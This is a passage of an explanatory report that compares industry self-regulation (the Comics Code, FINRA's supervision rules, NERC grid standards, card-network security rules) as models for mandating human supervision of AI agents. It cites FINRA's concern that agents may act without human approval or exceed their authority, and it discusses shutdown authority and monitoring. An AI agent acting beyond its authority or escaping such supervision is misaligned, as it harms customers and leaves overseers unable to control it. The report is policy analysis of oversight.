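In 1954 a Senate subcommittee held hearings on whether crime and horror comics encouraged juvenile delinquency. That October, publishers formed the Comics Magazine Association of America and adopted the Comics Code, a set of 41 provisions. The association's reviewers read each comic before publication and gave a seal only to those suitable for the youngest readers.

Publishers had tried a simpler code in 1948, but many of them stayed out and it achieved little. The new code had the support of the wholesalers who delivered comics and other magazines to newsstands. Amy Kiste Nyberg, a historian of the code, calls them its "enforcement arm" because they agreed to handle only comics with the seal, though they made exceptions for Dell Comics and Classics Illustrated. As in Hollywood in 1934, public pressure had also grown, so the wholesalers' support may not fully explain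 why the new code achieved more.

Their power is clearest in the case of William Gaines, whose EC Comics published some of the most notorious horror titles. He refused to join the association at first, but gave in when wholesalers would not carry his comics. He resigned in October 1955 after a quarrel over one story, closed his comics business and turned to *Mad* magazine, which did not need the seal. Other publishers closed in the same decade, though Nyberg also blames television and problems with distribution.

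The comics code survived Marvel's 1971 publication of three issues of *The Amazing Spider-Man* about drug abuse without the seal, though Marvel is popularly credited with breaking it. The federal health department had asked Marvel for an anti-drug story, but the association refused permission. According to Nyberg's account, which draws on the association's files, Marvel's request prompted a review, and publishers agreed on a more liberal code in December 1970, months before the first of the three issues appeared. In February the association summoned Marvel to a special meeting, where Marvel's representative promised to publish nothing else without the seal. The association then added a section on how to depict drugs. Marvel had shown that a large publisher could get away with one exception, but it stayed in the code for another thirty years.

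The more lasting change came during the 1970s, when specialist distributors began to take orders from comics shops and supply them directly, without the magazine wholesalers. The distributors and many of the shops were happy to sell comics without a seal, so new publishers could reach readers without joining the association, and some wrote for adults. The association's members later created separate imprints for these shops and did not submit those comics for review.

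When the remaining members discussed revising the code in 1982, they no longer agreed on it. Archie preferred to keep the 1971 version, and Marvel was willing to. DC called it an embarrassment that hindered its artists and writers, and considered dropping the seal. A looser code followed in 1989. By then comics were disappearing from general shops, where the seal still mattered. Marvel left in 2001 and introduced its own ratings. DC announced its departure in January 2011, and Archie, the last publisher to use the seal, soon followed.

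### Was competition to blame?

Ordinary competition can't explain why the codes failed when they did, because Hollywood's studios competed throughout the years when the Production Code was strongest, and comics publishers competed after 1954 too. While cinemas and wholesalers insisted on a seal, a producer gained little by breaking the rules, because its rivals' customers would never see the result. Rivals outside the code became a threat once they could sell work without a seal.

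Control of distribution only partly explains why the codes ended. The Production Code outlived the Paramount decision by twenty years, and the comics seal outlived the first specialist distributors by almost forty. The codes lasted partly because some old channels survived for a while, such as the studios' remaining cinemas and the newsstands, and probably also because some producers didn't want to leave, as Archie's loyalty suggests. Producers could abandon the codes once they had new outlets, and changing tastes gave them a reason to. Both associations tried to keep up by relaxing their rules, but this was difficult while a single standard had to suit both adults and small children.

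Television fits the usual explanation least well. In 1982 the networks still controlled the evening schedule, and most stations still subscribed to the code. Antitrust law ended the code's advertising limits because they restrained competition. The Paramount decision was also an antitrust case, so antitrust law was decisive in two of the three industries.

Campbell (1999), in *Self-Regulation and the Media*, studied these three industries among others and concluded that self-regulation rarely lives up to the claims made for it, though it has sometimes usefully supplemented government regulation. She identified five factors that may decide its success: the industry's incentives, the government's ability to regulate, measurable standards, public participation and the industry's structure. The broadcasters' code had very measurable standards, and the FCC could have replaced it with its own rules.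 Both probably helped the code last, but neither protected it from the antitrust suit.

These codes also differ from safety rules because all three restricted speech, which the government has less power to regulate. After the Burstyn decision, lawmakers could not easily threaten to censor films if the studios failed to do it themselves. When the broadcasters considered reviving their code in 2004, FCC chairman Michael Powell supported the idea because he did not want the government to write rules on indecency, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Powell endorses broadcast industry imposed code conduct* (2004). A rule that a named employee must approve certain payments by an AI agent governs conduct, so a government could more easily turn it into law.

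Some of the rules that distributors enforced deserved to end. The Production Code banned romance between black and white characters, and cinemas helped enforce that ban by insisting on the Code's seal. Many people wanted to see what the codes kept from them, whereas few want an AI agent to send their money to a fraudster. But many companies might like an agent that asks for approval less often.

App stores and cloud companies could refuse to carry agents that lack a minimum of human supervision, much as wholesalers refused comics without a seal. Checking for supervision would be harder, because reviewers could read a whole comic before it went on sale, whereas supervision happens after a company puts its agent to work. A company could also avoid both app stores and cloud companies by downloading a freely available model and running an agent on its own computers.

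## How does FINRA make brokers supervise their algorithms and AI tools?

Federal law requires any brokerage firm that deals with the American public to belong to FINRA. Such a firm can't escape FINRA's rules the way comics publishers escaped their code, by selling through shops that didn't ask for a seal. FINRA requires every member to supervise its own business, and both FINRA and the SEC have applied that duty to trading software for more than a decade. FINRA has also told members that the duty covers AI agents, but nearly everything it has published about agents so far is a reminder or a suggestion.

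### Where FINRA's power comes from

The Maloney Act of 1938 allowed associations of securities dealers to register with the SEC and police their own members. The National Association of Securities Dealers registered the following year. In 2007 it merged with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that regulated brokers to form FINRA.

Membership was optional at first, but the Act let members deny outsiders the discounts that dealers gave one another, so firms that stayed out struggled to compete. Comics wholesalers put similar pressure on publishers, but Congress had authorized the pressure on securities firms. The broadcasters had no such protection when the Justice Department sued them. In 1983 Congress made membership compulsory for nearly every firm that deals with the public.

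FINRA's rule proposals need the SEC's approval and often change in response to public comments (FINRA, 2026). The current supervision rules took effect on 1 December 2014 (FINRA, *Regulatory Notice 14-10*, 2014).

FINRA's examiners can demand records and testimony from any member or its employees, and FINRA can bar people who refuse. An examiner could use this power to demand an AI agent's logs, if the firm has kept any. If FINRA brings charges, a panel hears the case before any appeal to the SEC and the courts. The panel usually has one FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry.

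### Rule 3110, step by step

The main duty comes from FINRA's *3110. Supervision*, which requires every member firm to run a supervisory system "reasonably designed" to make its people comply with securities law and FINRA's rules. Compliance depends on the system rather than its results, so a broker's theft from a customer doesn't necessarily mean the firm broke Rule 3110. A firm may also break the rule by having a careless system, even if nobody has stolen anything.

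The rule also sets out what the system must contain:

1. The firm writes down its supervisory procedures and promptly amends them when the law or its own arrangements change.
2. It designates a registered principal, a manager who has qualified as a supervisor, for each type of securities business. It also assigns every broker to a particular supervisor, and keeps a record for at least three years of who supervised and when.
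3. A principal reviews the firm's transactions, its correspondence with customers and some internal messages, and leaves written evidence of each review.
4. The firm inspects its offices. It visits those that supervise others every year, and other branches at least every three years. The inspector can't work at the office or report to anyone who does.

For the third step, FINRA's notes to the rule allow a risk-based review, so the principal can concentrate on the trades most likely to break a rule instead of examining every trade. The fourth step has become less demanding. After a pilot program of nearly two years, FINRA moved in June 2026 to permanently let firms inspect brokers' homes and other remote offices without visiting them (Shaw, 2026, *FINRA moves to make remote inspections permanent for brokerages*).

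FINRA doesn't allow supervisors to supervise themselves or to have their pay set by people they supervise. A firm too small to meet these requirements must document why. Firms must also guard against leniency towards a broker who brings in a lot of revenue. An AI agent doesn't set anybody's pay, but a firm that saves a lot of money by using one has a similar reason to be lenient.

Rule 3110 is much more specific about customers' money. Each time a firm changes a customer's address or other account information, it must confirm the change with the customer, notify them or follow up, and be able to document that it did. Payments from a customer's account to someone else's require a similar procedure, though the firm may use risk-based criteria to judge whether an instruction is genuine. This comes close to the minimum for the wholesaler, that no payment goes to a changed bank account without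 a named employee's recorded decision. The rule applies whether a clerk or an AI agent makes the change. But FINRA doesn't require a person to contact the customer, so the software that made the change could also send the notice.

Rule 3120 also requires designated principals to test the firm's supervisory procedures, fix any faults they find and report to senior management at least once a year. Rule 3130 requires the chief executive to certify each year that the firm has processes for writing, testing and updating these procedures, but not that the procedures succeeded. The chief executive must also have discussed the processes with the chief compliance officer.

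### From brokers to trading software

FINRA wrote Rule 3110 with people in mind and has since interpreted it to cover software. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 15-09* (2015) dealt with algorithmic trading, in which a computer program decides what to trade, when or how. It said firms "must" have procedures to review and test any trading algorithm they use, from its development to its performance in the market.

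The rest of the notice lists practices firms "should consider". A firm might have someone other than the programmer test an algorithm, try it on a small scale, and watch it in real time after any change. It might keep a plain description of what the algorithm is for, so that a supervisor doesn't have to read the code, and make sure staff can disable the algorithm in very few steps. FINRA drew most of these ideas from problems its staff had found at particular firms. It warned that a firm could adopt them and still fall short of its legal duties.

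The SEC had already gone further. Its rule *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), published in the Federal Register, requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls that stop orders before they reach the market if they would exceed a preset credit or capital limit or look like mistakes. The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of these safeguards, according to the official text on govinfo, and its surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of completed trades.

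This market access rule requires each firm to set its own limits, in amounts that suit its business, and connect them to the system that sends orders. The firm's chief executive must also certify every year that the controls comply.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a New Jersey broker, handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. It had been subject to the market access rule for just over a year when its software malfunctioned on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings, begins its account with code that the firm had stopped using nine years earlier.

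Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. An old function called Power Peg was still on the router's servers. It had relied on a counter to stop sending small orders once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the code and did not retest Power Peg.

In late July 2012 Knight installed new code on the router to join a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders. The code reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and Knight had no procedure requiring a colleague to check.

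When trading opened, seven servers worked properly and the eighth started Power Peg. Without the counter, it kept sending orders. Knight had received 212 orders from customers, but its router made 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up holding about $3.5 billion of stocks it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of others it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions.

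Knight's staff had several chances to notice the problem. From 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, the firm's systems sent them 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior employees saw a large position growing on their risk-monitoring screen. But the screen didn't display the firm's limits, fell behind when trading was heavy and couldn't stop orders. The account where the trades were accumulating had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to any system that could enforce it.

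Knight also had no written plan for such an emergency. Its technicians tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, which started Power Peg on those as well.

Knight had people watching the system, but they had no clear instructions about when to disconnect it. A firm-wide limit that automatically blocked further orders would not have depended on anyone noticing the problem or being willing to act. With software this fast, people supervise most effectively beforehand, by setting the limits and deciding who may shut it down.

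The SEC also concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the accident. Kitchen Soap's *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), an engineer's response, objected to treating the order as a full explanation of the accident. Naming the check that would have caught a known mistake is easier than deciding beforehand which of many possible checks a reasonable firm should have, and "reasonably designed" requires the harder judgment. This objection applies less to the lack of an automatic firm-wide limit, because the market access rule already required one.

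Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under the rule. The penalty was less than 3% of the trading loss, which had nearly bankrupted the firm, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). By July 2013, Knight's parent company had combined with another firm, GETCO.

The five-firm example doesn't explain this failure very well. Its firms skimp on supervision because others bear most of the harm, whereas Knight itself bore an enormous loss. The accident gave some other traders worse prices and some better ones. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed its controls and decided that they satisfied the rule, without asking what would happen if the router malfunctioned. A few months later, in October 2011, the firm lost nearly $7.5 million when it accidentally traded on test data. It fixed that fault but didn't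 look for others like it. Outside examiners may be useful even when a firm has a strong incentive to be careful, because they can ask questions the firm has missed.

The chief executive's certificate didn't help either. In March 2012 he certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the market access rule, when he should have certified that its controls actually complied. He didn't notice the drafting error, and the SEC treated it as a violation. Yet FINRA's Rule 3130 requires a chief executive to certify only that the firm has processes. A similar certificate for AI agents would be of little use unless it covered the controls themselves.

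### What FINRA has told firms about AI

FINRA's guidance on generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, began with *Regulatory Notice 24-09* (2024), which reminded members that FINRA's rules apply to these tools as they apply to any other technology. Mayer Brown's *FINRA Reminds Members of Regulatory Obligations When Using Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) points out that the notice created no new requirements. The obligations are the same whether a firm builds its own tool or uses somebody else's, according to ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA Reminds BDs of Their Duties When Using AI* (2024), so a broker remains responsible for supervision even when a supplier provides the software.

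FINRA first discussed the risks of AI agents in its 2026 oversight report, as Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) notes. The annual report tells members what FINRA's examiners have seen and what worries them. Its section on generative AI, FINRA's *GenAI*, warns that agents may act without human approval, exceed their authority, or take so many steps that nobody can reconstruct how they reached a result. It then says firms' considerations "may include" how to monitor an agent's access to systems, where to put a human in the loop, how to track what the agent does, and how to restrict it.

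FINRA let firms decide where human review belongs and didn't say that any action always needs it. Some readers made the report sound stricter. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) took it to mean that FINRA expects at least some human oversight, modified quality-control testing, or both. FINRA wrote that firms using AI for supervision "may consider" the model's accuracy and reliability in their procedures, but FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026* changed this to "must consider".

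Such readings probably give FINRA's suggestions some force. A compliance officer who expects an examiner to ask about human review will want an answer ready. But a firm under pressure to cut costs can correctly point out that FINRA has never required human review.

In January 2026, FINRA described what its staff had learned from member firms that were trying out AI agents. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert, FINRA's chief regulatory operations officer, listed six types: agents that talk to customers or staff, write software, detect fraud, watch for suspicious trading, automate office work, and execute trades. He cautioned that agents may lack the transparency and predictability that ordinary supervision assumes. This document, too, carried a disclaimer that it created no new requirements.

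FINRA may soon loosen one of its firmest requirements for human approval, partly because of AI. A principal must now approve most advertisements and other communications with retail investors before a firm uses them. In *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026), FINRA asked for comments by 11 September on a plan to change this. According to FindKnowDo's *FINRA Seeks Comment on Making Communication Rules Principles-Based*, each firm would write its own procedures for deciding which communications need advance approval, such as those about complex products. FINRA argued that approving everything beforehand is difficult when social media moves fast and AI generates so much material.

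That is a reasonable concern, since a principal who had to read a thousand AI-written posts would soon suffer from approval fatigue. But the plan would replace a rule that an examiner can easily check with one that depends on each firm's judgment of risk.

FINRA's newest and most specific advice is in its oversight report for 2027, published on 7 December 2026. FINRA suggests that firms give AI agents narrow access to their systems, keep them out of trading, payments and changes to customers' accounts, log their activity in detail, and establish clear authority to shut them down (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*). A quarter of FINRA's members now say they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. A firm that followed the advice on trading could not use the trade-execution agents on Ruppert's list, but the advice is not a rule,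 so firms can still use them.

### Does "reasonable" supervision set a minimum?

Rule 3110 already prohibits a broker from using an AI agent without supervising it. If the agent sent false statements to customers, FINRA could charge the firm with poor supervision without first writing a rule about agents. Snell & Wilmer's *FINRA’s 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* (2025) argues that a firm's duties change materially once its AI can take action as well as generate content. This makes sense under a general standard, because supervision that is reasonable for a tool that summarizes documents may not be enough for one that moves money.

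A minimum standard also needs an objective measure of compliance, like the one FERC requires in each power-grid standard. Parts of Rule 3110 would meet that requirement, because an examiner can check whether a firm designated a principal for its retail business or inspected a branch on time. The phrase "reasonably designed" would not meet it by itself. If a firm reviews one in a hundred of its agent's emails to customers, two competent examiners could disagree about whether that is enough.

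The table sorts the existing duties and FINRA's advice by the three forms of human supervision.

| Form of supervision | What binds brokers now | What FINRA suggests for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before the action | A principal approves most retail communications; automatic limits block excessive or apparently mistaken orders | Deciding where to put a human in the loop |
| Live monitoring | Surveillance staff receive immediate reports of trades | Tracking the agent's actions, with clear authority to shut it down |
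| Review afterwards | A principal reviews transactions and records the review | Keeping detailed activity logs |

The duties in the middle column apply to an agent only if its work involves the activities they cover. An agent that sends orders to an exchange already has a real minimum level of supervision, because the market access rule covers every order that a broker sends there. Most of that minimum consists of automatic limits rather than human attention, which Knight's experience suggests is sensible. An agent that changes a customer's address is subject to the rule about confirming changes. A firm whose agent answers customers' questions or sorts their complaints has mainly the general duty to go by.

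Rule 3110 also leaves a gap because it requires a firm to assign a supervisor to each registered person, and an AI agent isn't a registered person. The principal in charge of the business that uses the agent is responsible for what it does, but may also be responsible for dozens of brokers and several other tools. No provision requires anyone to know what a particular agent is doing and be able to stop it.

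The reasonable supervision standard therefore lets FINRA hold a firm responsible for its agents, but it does not guarantee that a named person approves, watches, stops or reviews what each agent does. FINRA could partly fix this by turning one of its suggestions into a rule. For example, it could require every agent to have a named employee with the authority and the means to shut it down. An examiner could check compliance by asking for the employee's name and testing the shutdown mechanism.

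Such a rule would still apply only to brokers that use agents, whereas the AI self-regulator Thomas proposes would regulate only developers. A broker can refuse to buy an agent without a working off switch, but FINRA can't order the developer to build one.

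## How did power grid reliability standards become mandatory?

NERC, the self-regulator of the North American power grid, could not enforce its own rules for its first 39 years. Congress changed the law in 2005 to make them enforceable, two years after a blackout that began in Ohio, where a utility's operators didn't know that their alarm software had stopped working. The grid's rules are more specific about what an operator must be able to see and do than FINRA's, which mostly let each broker decide who watches an algorithm and how closely. This makes the grid's rules a closer model for human supervision of AI agents.

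### Four decades of voluntary rules

In November 1965 a blackout cut power to 30 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario. According to NERC's *Milestones*, a 1967 bill would have created a council to coordinate the power companies. The bill never became law, but it prompted the utilities to form their own council, NERC, which began work on 1 June 1968. After another blackout hit New York City in 1977, Congress allowed the federal government to propose reliability standards, but only voluntary ones, and the government never proposed any.

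NERC relied on reciprocity, peer pressure and the companies' shared interest in a working grid, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). That may have been enough while each utility had its own territory and seldom competed with its neighbours. In the 1990s new federal rules opened the wholesale electricity market to competition, and independent generators and traders entered it. In an emergency, a utility now had to rely on companies that might also be taking its business.

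NERC's board declared in 1992 that its rules should be mandatory. Two large blackouts in the West in 1996 led some utilities there to sign contracts agreeing to pay fines for breaking certain standards, but these contracts bound only the companies that signed. In 1997 a government task force and a NERC panel each concluded that a more competitive market needed mandatory rules. Both wanted an independent self-regulator to enforce the rules, which would require an act of Congress.

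The industry was not fully united. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Special Report* (1998) describes a meeting that sent the draft legislation back for more work. One industry representative there called reliability "a self-correcting issue", because something would go wrong and then people would fix it. Kate Thomas (2001) reported in *NERC's plan to set electric grid standards raises questions* that NERC had stopped waiting for Congress and replaced its 47-member board, which included owners of power lines, with ten independent members. This alarmed parts of the industry, but NERC still had no power to punish anyone.

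A few days before the 2003 blackout, NERC warned of "a marked increase in the number and seriousness of violations", according to Electricity Forum's *North American Electric Reliability Council Warned of Potential Blackout*. NERC was lobbying for a new law at the time, so it had a reason to make the trend sound alarming.

### The blackout of 14 August 2003

Electricity is too expensive to store in bulk, and when one line fails, its power shifts at once onto the others. NERC's central rule, the "N minus 1" criterion, was therefore that operators should run the grid so that it could withstand the loss of its most important line or generator. After such a loss, they had 30 minutes to make the grid able to withstand another.

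FirstEnergy, which ran the grid in northern Ohio, lost a large generator on Lake Erie at 1:31 p.m. It didn't check whether its system could survive another loss, and it didn't routinely make such checks.

A regional coordinator, the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), was also supposed to be monitoring the grid. Soon after noon, a MISO analyst switched off the automatic trigger for the computer model of the grid while he fixed an error in its data. He got the model working by running it manually, but forgot to switch the trigger back on and went to lunch. MISO discovered the mistake at about 2:40 p.m., but the model then failed again because nobody had entered the outage of a line in southern Ohio. MISO's tools weren't fully working until 4:04 p.m.

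FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled soon after 2:14 p.m. The operators got no warning, so they took the lack of alarms to mean that all was well. At 2:41 the server that ran the software failed too. A backup server took over the stalled program and failed 13 minutes later. Automatic pages alerted the company's computer staff, who restarted the first server by 3:08 and believed they had fixed the problem. They hadn't told the control room about the failures, and they didn't ask the operators whether the alarms were working again.

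While both servers were down, the operators' screens took up to 59 seconds to refresh instead of the usual one to three. The pens on the chart recorders kept drawing flat lines at the last reading. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found no sign that anyone noticed the flat lines.

Between 3:05 and 3:41 p.m., three of FirstEnergy's main lines shut down after touching trees that had grown too tall. The lines were carrying 44%, 88% and 93% of their emergency ratings, so none was overloaded. Each failure pushed more power onto the remaining lines.

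American Electric Power, a neighbouring utility, called FirstEnergy at 2:32 about a brief fault on a line the two companies shared. FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the report. MISO, a nuclear plant and FirstEnergy's own field staff also called with signs of trouble. No operator told the computer staff that the alarms weren't working until 3:42, after the third line had failed. By then the operators thought the grid was too precarious to risk restarting the whole computer system.

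The smaller lines in northern Ohio then failed, as did another main line just before 4:06, and within minutes the failure had spread as far as New York and Ontario. About 50 million people in eight states and Ontario lost power, with 61,800 megawatts of demand cut off. Some parts of the United States had no electricity for four days. Estimates of the cost to the United States ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion.

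The investigators calculated that FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before the last main line failed. That is about a fortieth of the demand that eventually lost power.

### Would enforceable rules have prevented it?

NERC found seven violations of its policies. FirstEnergy committed four of them, including failing to restore its safety margin after losing the first line and failing to warn its neighbours. The other three involved MISO and PJM, the coordinator for the adjoining region. NERC couldn't fine any of them or make a company fix faults that an audit had found. Its audits had been neither regular nor thorough.

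Michehl Gent, NERC's president, claimed in Electricity Forum's *North American Power Officials want a Regulated Fix* that the blackout would have been prevented if a law had been passed five years earlier. The task force wrote more cautiously that mandatory compliance with clear standards "might" have prevented it. Many of NERC's standards weren't clear, and some were so ambiguous that FirstEnergy could read them as allowing its inadequate practices.

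The best evidence against Gent's claim is that NERC had no standard for trimming trees. FirstEnergy trimmed the trees near its lines every five years, as many other utilities did. It also flew over each line twice a year, but the distance between a tree and the line above it is hard to judge from the air. A study for the investigation concluded that FirstEnergy's trimming was within common industry practice and that common practice wasn't good enough. Fines for breaking the rules of 2003 would have done little to improve trimming. FERC's later rule against "lowest common denominator" standards addresses exactly this problem of inadequate common practice.

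The first of the task force's 46 recommendations was a law to make the standards mandatory and enforceable. The task force also wanted regulators to approve NERC's funding, because the money came from regional councils whose members NERC was supposed to police. It also recommended an independent study of how competition and industry restructuring affected reliability.

### Section 215 and the first 83 standards

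The Energy Policy Act of August 2005 added section 215 to the Federal Power Act. That section lets FERC certify one organization to write and enforce reliability standards for the grid, and FERC chose NERC in July 2006. The standards bind every company that uses, owns or operates part of the high-voltage grid, whether or not it joins NERC. FINRA's rules, by contrast, bind firms through their membership. A law on AI agents could likewise follow the grid model and bind both the wholesaler that uses an agent and the laboratory that built it, without requiring either to join an organization.

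The industry still writes the rules. According to *Double Deference in Administrative Law*, an industry committee decides whether a proposed standard goes ahead and appoints a team to draft it. The team takes public comments and oversees any field tests. Hundreds of registered voters, including utilities, large customers, state regulators and consumer groups, then vote on the draft. To pass, the draft needs 60% of the weighted vote, in which generators count for far more than consumer groups. NERC's trustees can accept or reject a draft that passes but can't amend it.

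FERC can then approve the standard or send it back. It can also order NERC to produce a standard on a particular problem, but it can't write or edit one itself, whereas the SEC can amend FINRA's rules. FERC must give "due weight" to NERC's technical expertise, except on questions of competition.

At first this gave the industry something close to a veto, since the voters could reject a standard that FERC had ordered. After several stand-offs, NERC lowered the required majority from two thirds to 60% and gave its trustees more authority to draft standards. The process remained slow, and the average standard took more than three years.

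FERC approved the first 83 standards on 15 March 2007, but told NERC to improve 56 of them. All 83 became enforceable on 18 June 2007, with fines of up to $1 million a day. Inflation adjustments have since raised that limit above $1.5 million. NERC delegated day-to-day monitoring and enforcement to eight regional bodies, six of which remain. A company can contest a violation much as a broker can, with FERC taking the SEC's role.

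Trees near power lines were one cause of the blackout, and in April 2004 the task force asked for enforceable rules on the clearance around lines. NERC's board adopted a standard, FAC-003, in February 2006, and FERC approved it the next year as one of 83 standards. It required owners of major lines to have a written program for managing vegetation but mostly let them choose their own clearances and inspection schedules, so an owner could comply by following a poor program.

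FERC ordered improvements, and in 2013 it approved a version of the standard that set minimum distances between trees and power lines and required an inspection every calendar year. A tree inside the minimum distance is now a violation even if it never touches the line. An inspector can measure the gap, so the regional body can start a case without waiting for a blackout. FERC also ordered tests of the distances, which showed that some were too short, and NERC lengthened them.

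### Authority to act and a duty to watch

Under NERC's voluntary policies, operators in 2003 already had the authority to relieve an overloaded grid and were expected to use it. FirstEnergy's operators could hardly do so because they didn't know anything was wrong. The policies also required a coordinator such as MISO to have authority over the companies it monitored, but FirstEnergy hadn't signed the agreement that would have given MISO that authority. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force thought MISO should have issued orders anyway.

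A utility could show that it complied with PER-001, one of the first 83 standards, by having written procedures that let its operators act immediately, and even cut off customers, without a superior's approval. NERC has since retired PER-001, and its current operating standard puts the duty to act on the company instead.

An operator who disconnects several hundred thousand homes will hear complaints immediately, but if the disconnection works, nobody will see the disaster it prevented. The task force therefore recommended protecting operators from lawsuits and retaliation when they cut off customers under approved guidelines.

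A manager who stops an AI agent is in a similar position on a smaller scale. That day's figures will show the late payments but not the fraud she prevented. If she has to ask her boss first, or expects to get into trouble afterwards, she may wait too long. An examiner could ask to see a written procedure that lets her stop the agent on her own authority, just as a NERC auditor could under PER-001.

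The monitoring rules have become stricter. A company that operates transmission lines must now ensure that its grid is assessed at least every 30 minutes. Since April 2018 it must also have a monitor that alerts operators when their alarm software fails, which is what happened at FirstEnergy nearly fifteen years earlier. The wholesaler's manager needs the same protection when she watches her agent's payments, because if the list freezes, she may think the agent has nothing to do.

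Neither of these rules requires a person to do the monitoring. Software can carry out the half-hourly assessment, and the rule's wording doesn't exclude an AI system. The utility would remain responsible for the result, as a broker does under FINRA's Rule 3110, and certified operators would still have to staff the control room. But if the AI system went wrong without visible signs, operators who were used to accepting its assessments could be in as bad a position as FirstEnergy's were.

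### A shared grid and a shared stake

Power companies have an unusually strong reason to care how their neighbours operate. FirstEnergy's overgrown trees helped cause the blackout in New York, regardless of how well trees were trimmed there. How strong this reason is depends on how the grids are connected. Québec connects to its neighbours mainly through direct-current links, which act as buffers, and it escaped the blackout almost entirely.

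The companies can also see some of one another's failures. American Electric Power noticed the fault on the shared line from its own end and called FirstEnergy three times that afternoon.

None of this made FirstEnergy trim its trees. As in the five-firm example, it would have paid the whole cost of extra trimming and borne only part of the harm from a blackout. But the shared grid probably helped make much of the power industry willing, by 2005, to accept rules that bound everyone. NERC had spent more than a decade asking for binding rules. According to NERC, its members and other interested parties overwhelmingly supported the standards it adopted in February 2005, although compliance was still voluntary then.

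AI companies have weaker ties to one another than utilities do. If the wholesaler's agent pays a fraudster, other companies' agents keep working. No developer can watch a rival's agents the way American Electric Power could watch its end of a shared line. Many businesses build their agents on the same few models, so one fault could appear in thousands of agents at once. That gives each business a reason to care about its supplier's conduct, but not about how carefully the supplier's other customers supervise their agents.

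AI developers also share a reputation, much as nuclear utilities do. But a shared reputation spreads the harm from an accident less reliably than a power line does, because each developer can hope that people will blame only the company whose agent caused it.

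## How do card networks enforce security rules by contract?

Visa and Mastercard hold millions of merchants to detailed security rules, although no law like the one behind the grid standards requires compliance. Merchants that want to take cards sign a contract that contains the rules. The networks control access to customers, as cinemas and magazine wholesalers once did for films and comics, and few shops can manage without cards. In 2026 Visa added rules for purchases made by AI agents.

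### The security standard

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) applies to any business that stores, processes or transmits card data. The card companies agreed on a first version in December 2004. On 7 September 2006, American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard and Visa announced a council to maintain it (PCI Security Standards Council, *Five Leading Payment Brands Unite to Strengthen Global Data Security*, 2006). The council says its five founders share its ownership and governance equally.

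The standard has twelve main requirements, which break down into several hundred smaller ones. A business must, for example, encrypt card numbers sent over public networks, give each user a separate login, keep logs and test its defences regularly. Some rules are easy to check. A merchant may not keep the three-digit security code from a customer's card after the bank has authorized the payment, so an assessor who finds a file of these codes has found a violation.

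Version 4.0, published in March 2022, contained 64 new requirements. Businesses had until 31 March 2025 to meet 51 of them, according to a discussion published by the PCI Security Standards Council. One of the 51 requires companies to use software to review their security logs, which suggests that the drafters doubted people would read them all. A June 2024 revision, version 4.0.1, added and deleted no requirements. It has been the only valid version since the end of 2024, according to the consultancy Elevate Consult.

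### From the network to the shop

The council writes the standard, but the card companies and the merchants' banks enforce it, as PrismPay's *Payment Card Industry Security Standards Council* points out. Visa has rules for the financial institutions in its network and refers merchants to their agreement with their own bank, known as the acquirer. The acquirer promises Visa that its merchants will comply, and each merchant promises the acquirer that it will comply.

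How a merchant proves its compliance depends mostly on its size. Visa's levels are typical:

| Visa payments a year | Usual proof of compliance |
|---|---|
| More than 6 million | Yearly assessment by an outside assessor or a qualified internal one |
| 1 million to 6 million | Yearly self-assessment questionnaire |
| 20,000 to 1 million online | Yearly self-assessment questionnaire |
| Fewer | Whatever the acquirer requires, often a questionnaire |

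Many merchants must also have an approved company scan their internet-facing systems every three months. The council trains and certifies the outside assessors, but the merchant chooses and pays its own assessor. A corner shop with one card terminal fills in a short form and may never meet an assessor.

If a merchant breaks the rules, the network fines the acquirer, which passes the fine on under its own contract with the merchant. After a theft of card data, the network can also charge the acquirer for the issuing banks' fraud losses and the cost of replacing cards. The acquirer recovers that money from the merchant too.

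As a last resort, the acquirer stops processing the merchant's card payments. It may also add the merchant to a Mastercard list that other acquirers check before they accept a new customer, and the entry stays for five years. The networks can also cut off larger companies. In 2005, after a breach at CardSystems Solutions exposed about 40 million accounts, Visa and American Express said they would stop letting the company process their payments, and it was sold within months.

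The card network does most of what an SRO and its supervising agency would do together. It adopts the rules, decides whether somebody has broken them and sets the penalty, and no agency approves the rules or hears appeals. The main threat is losing the ability to take card payments. Courts still enforce the contracts, regulators can punish careless security under general consumer law, and Nevada has written PCI DSS into a statute.

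Charging merchants for the issuing banks' losses also gives them a reason to be careful even if nobody inspects them. In the five-firm example, each firm bore only a fifth of the harm it caused, whereas a merchant that has to reimburse the banks bears much more. But the merchant is charged only after somebody traces a breach to it, and a small shop may go bankrupt before paying.

### Certified and breached

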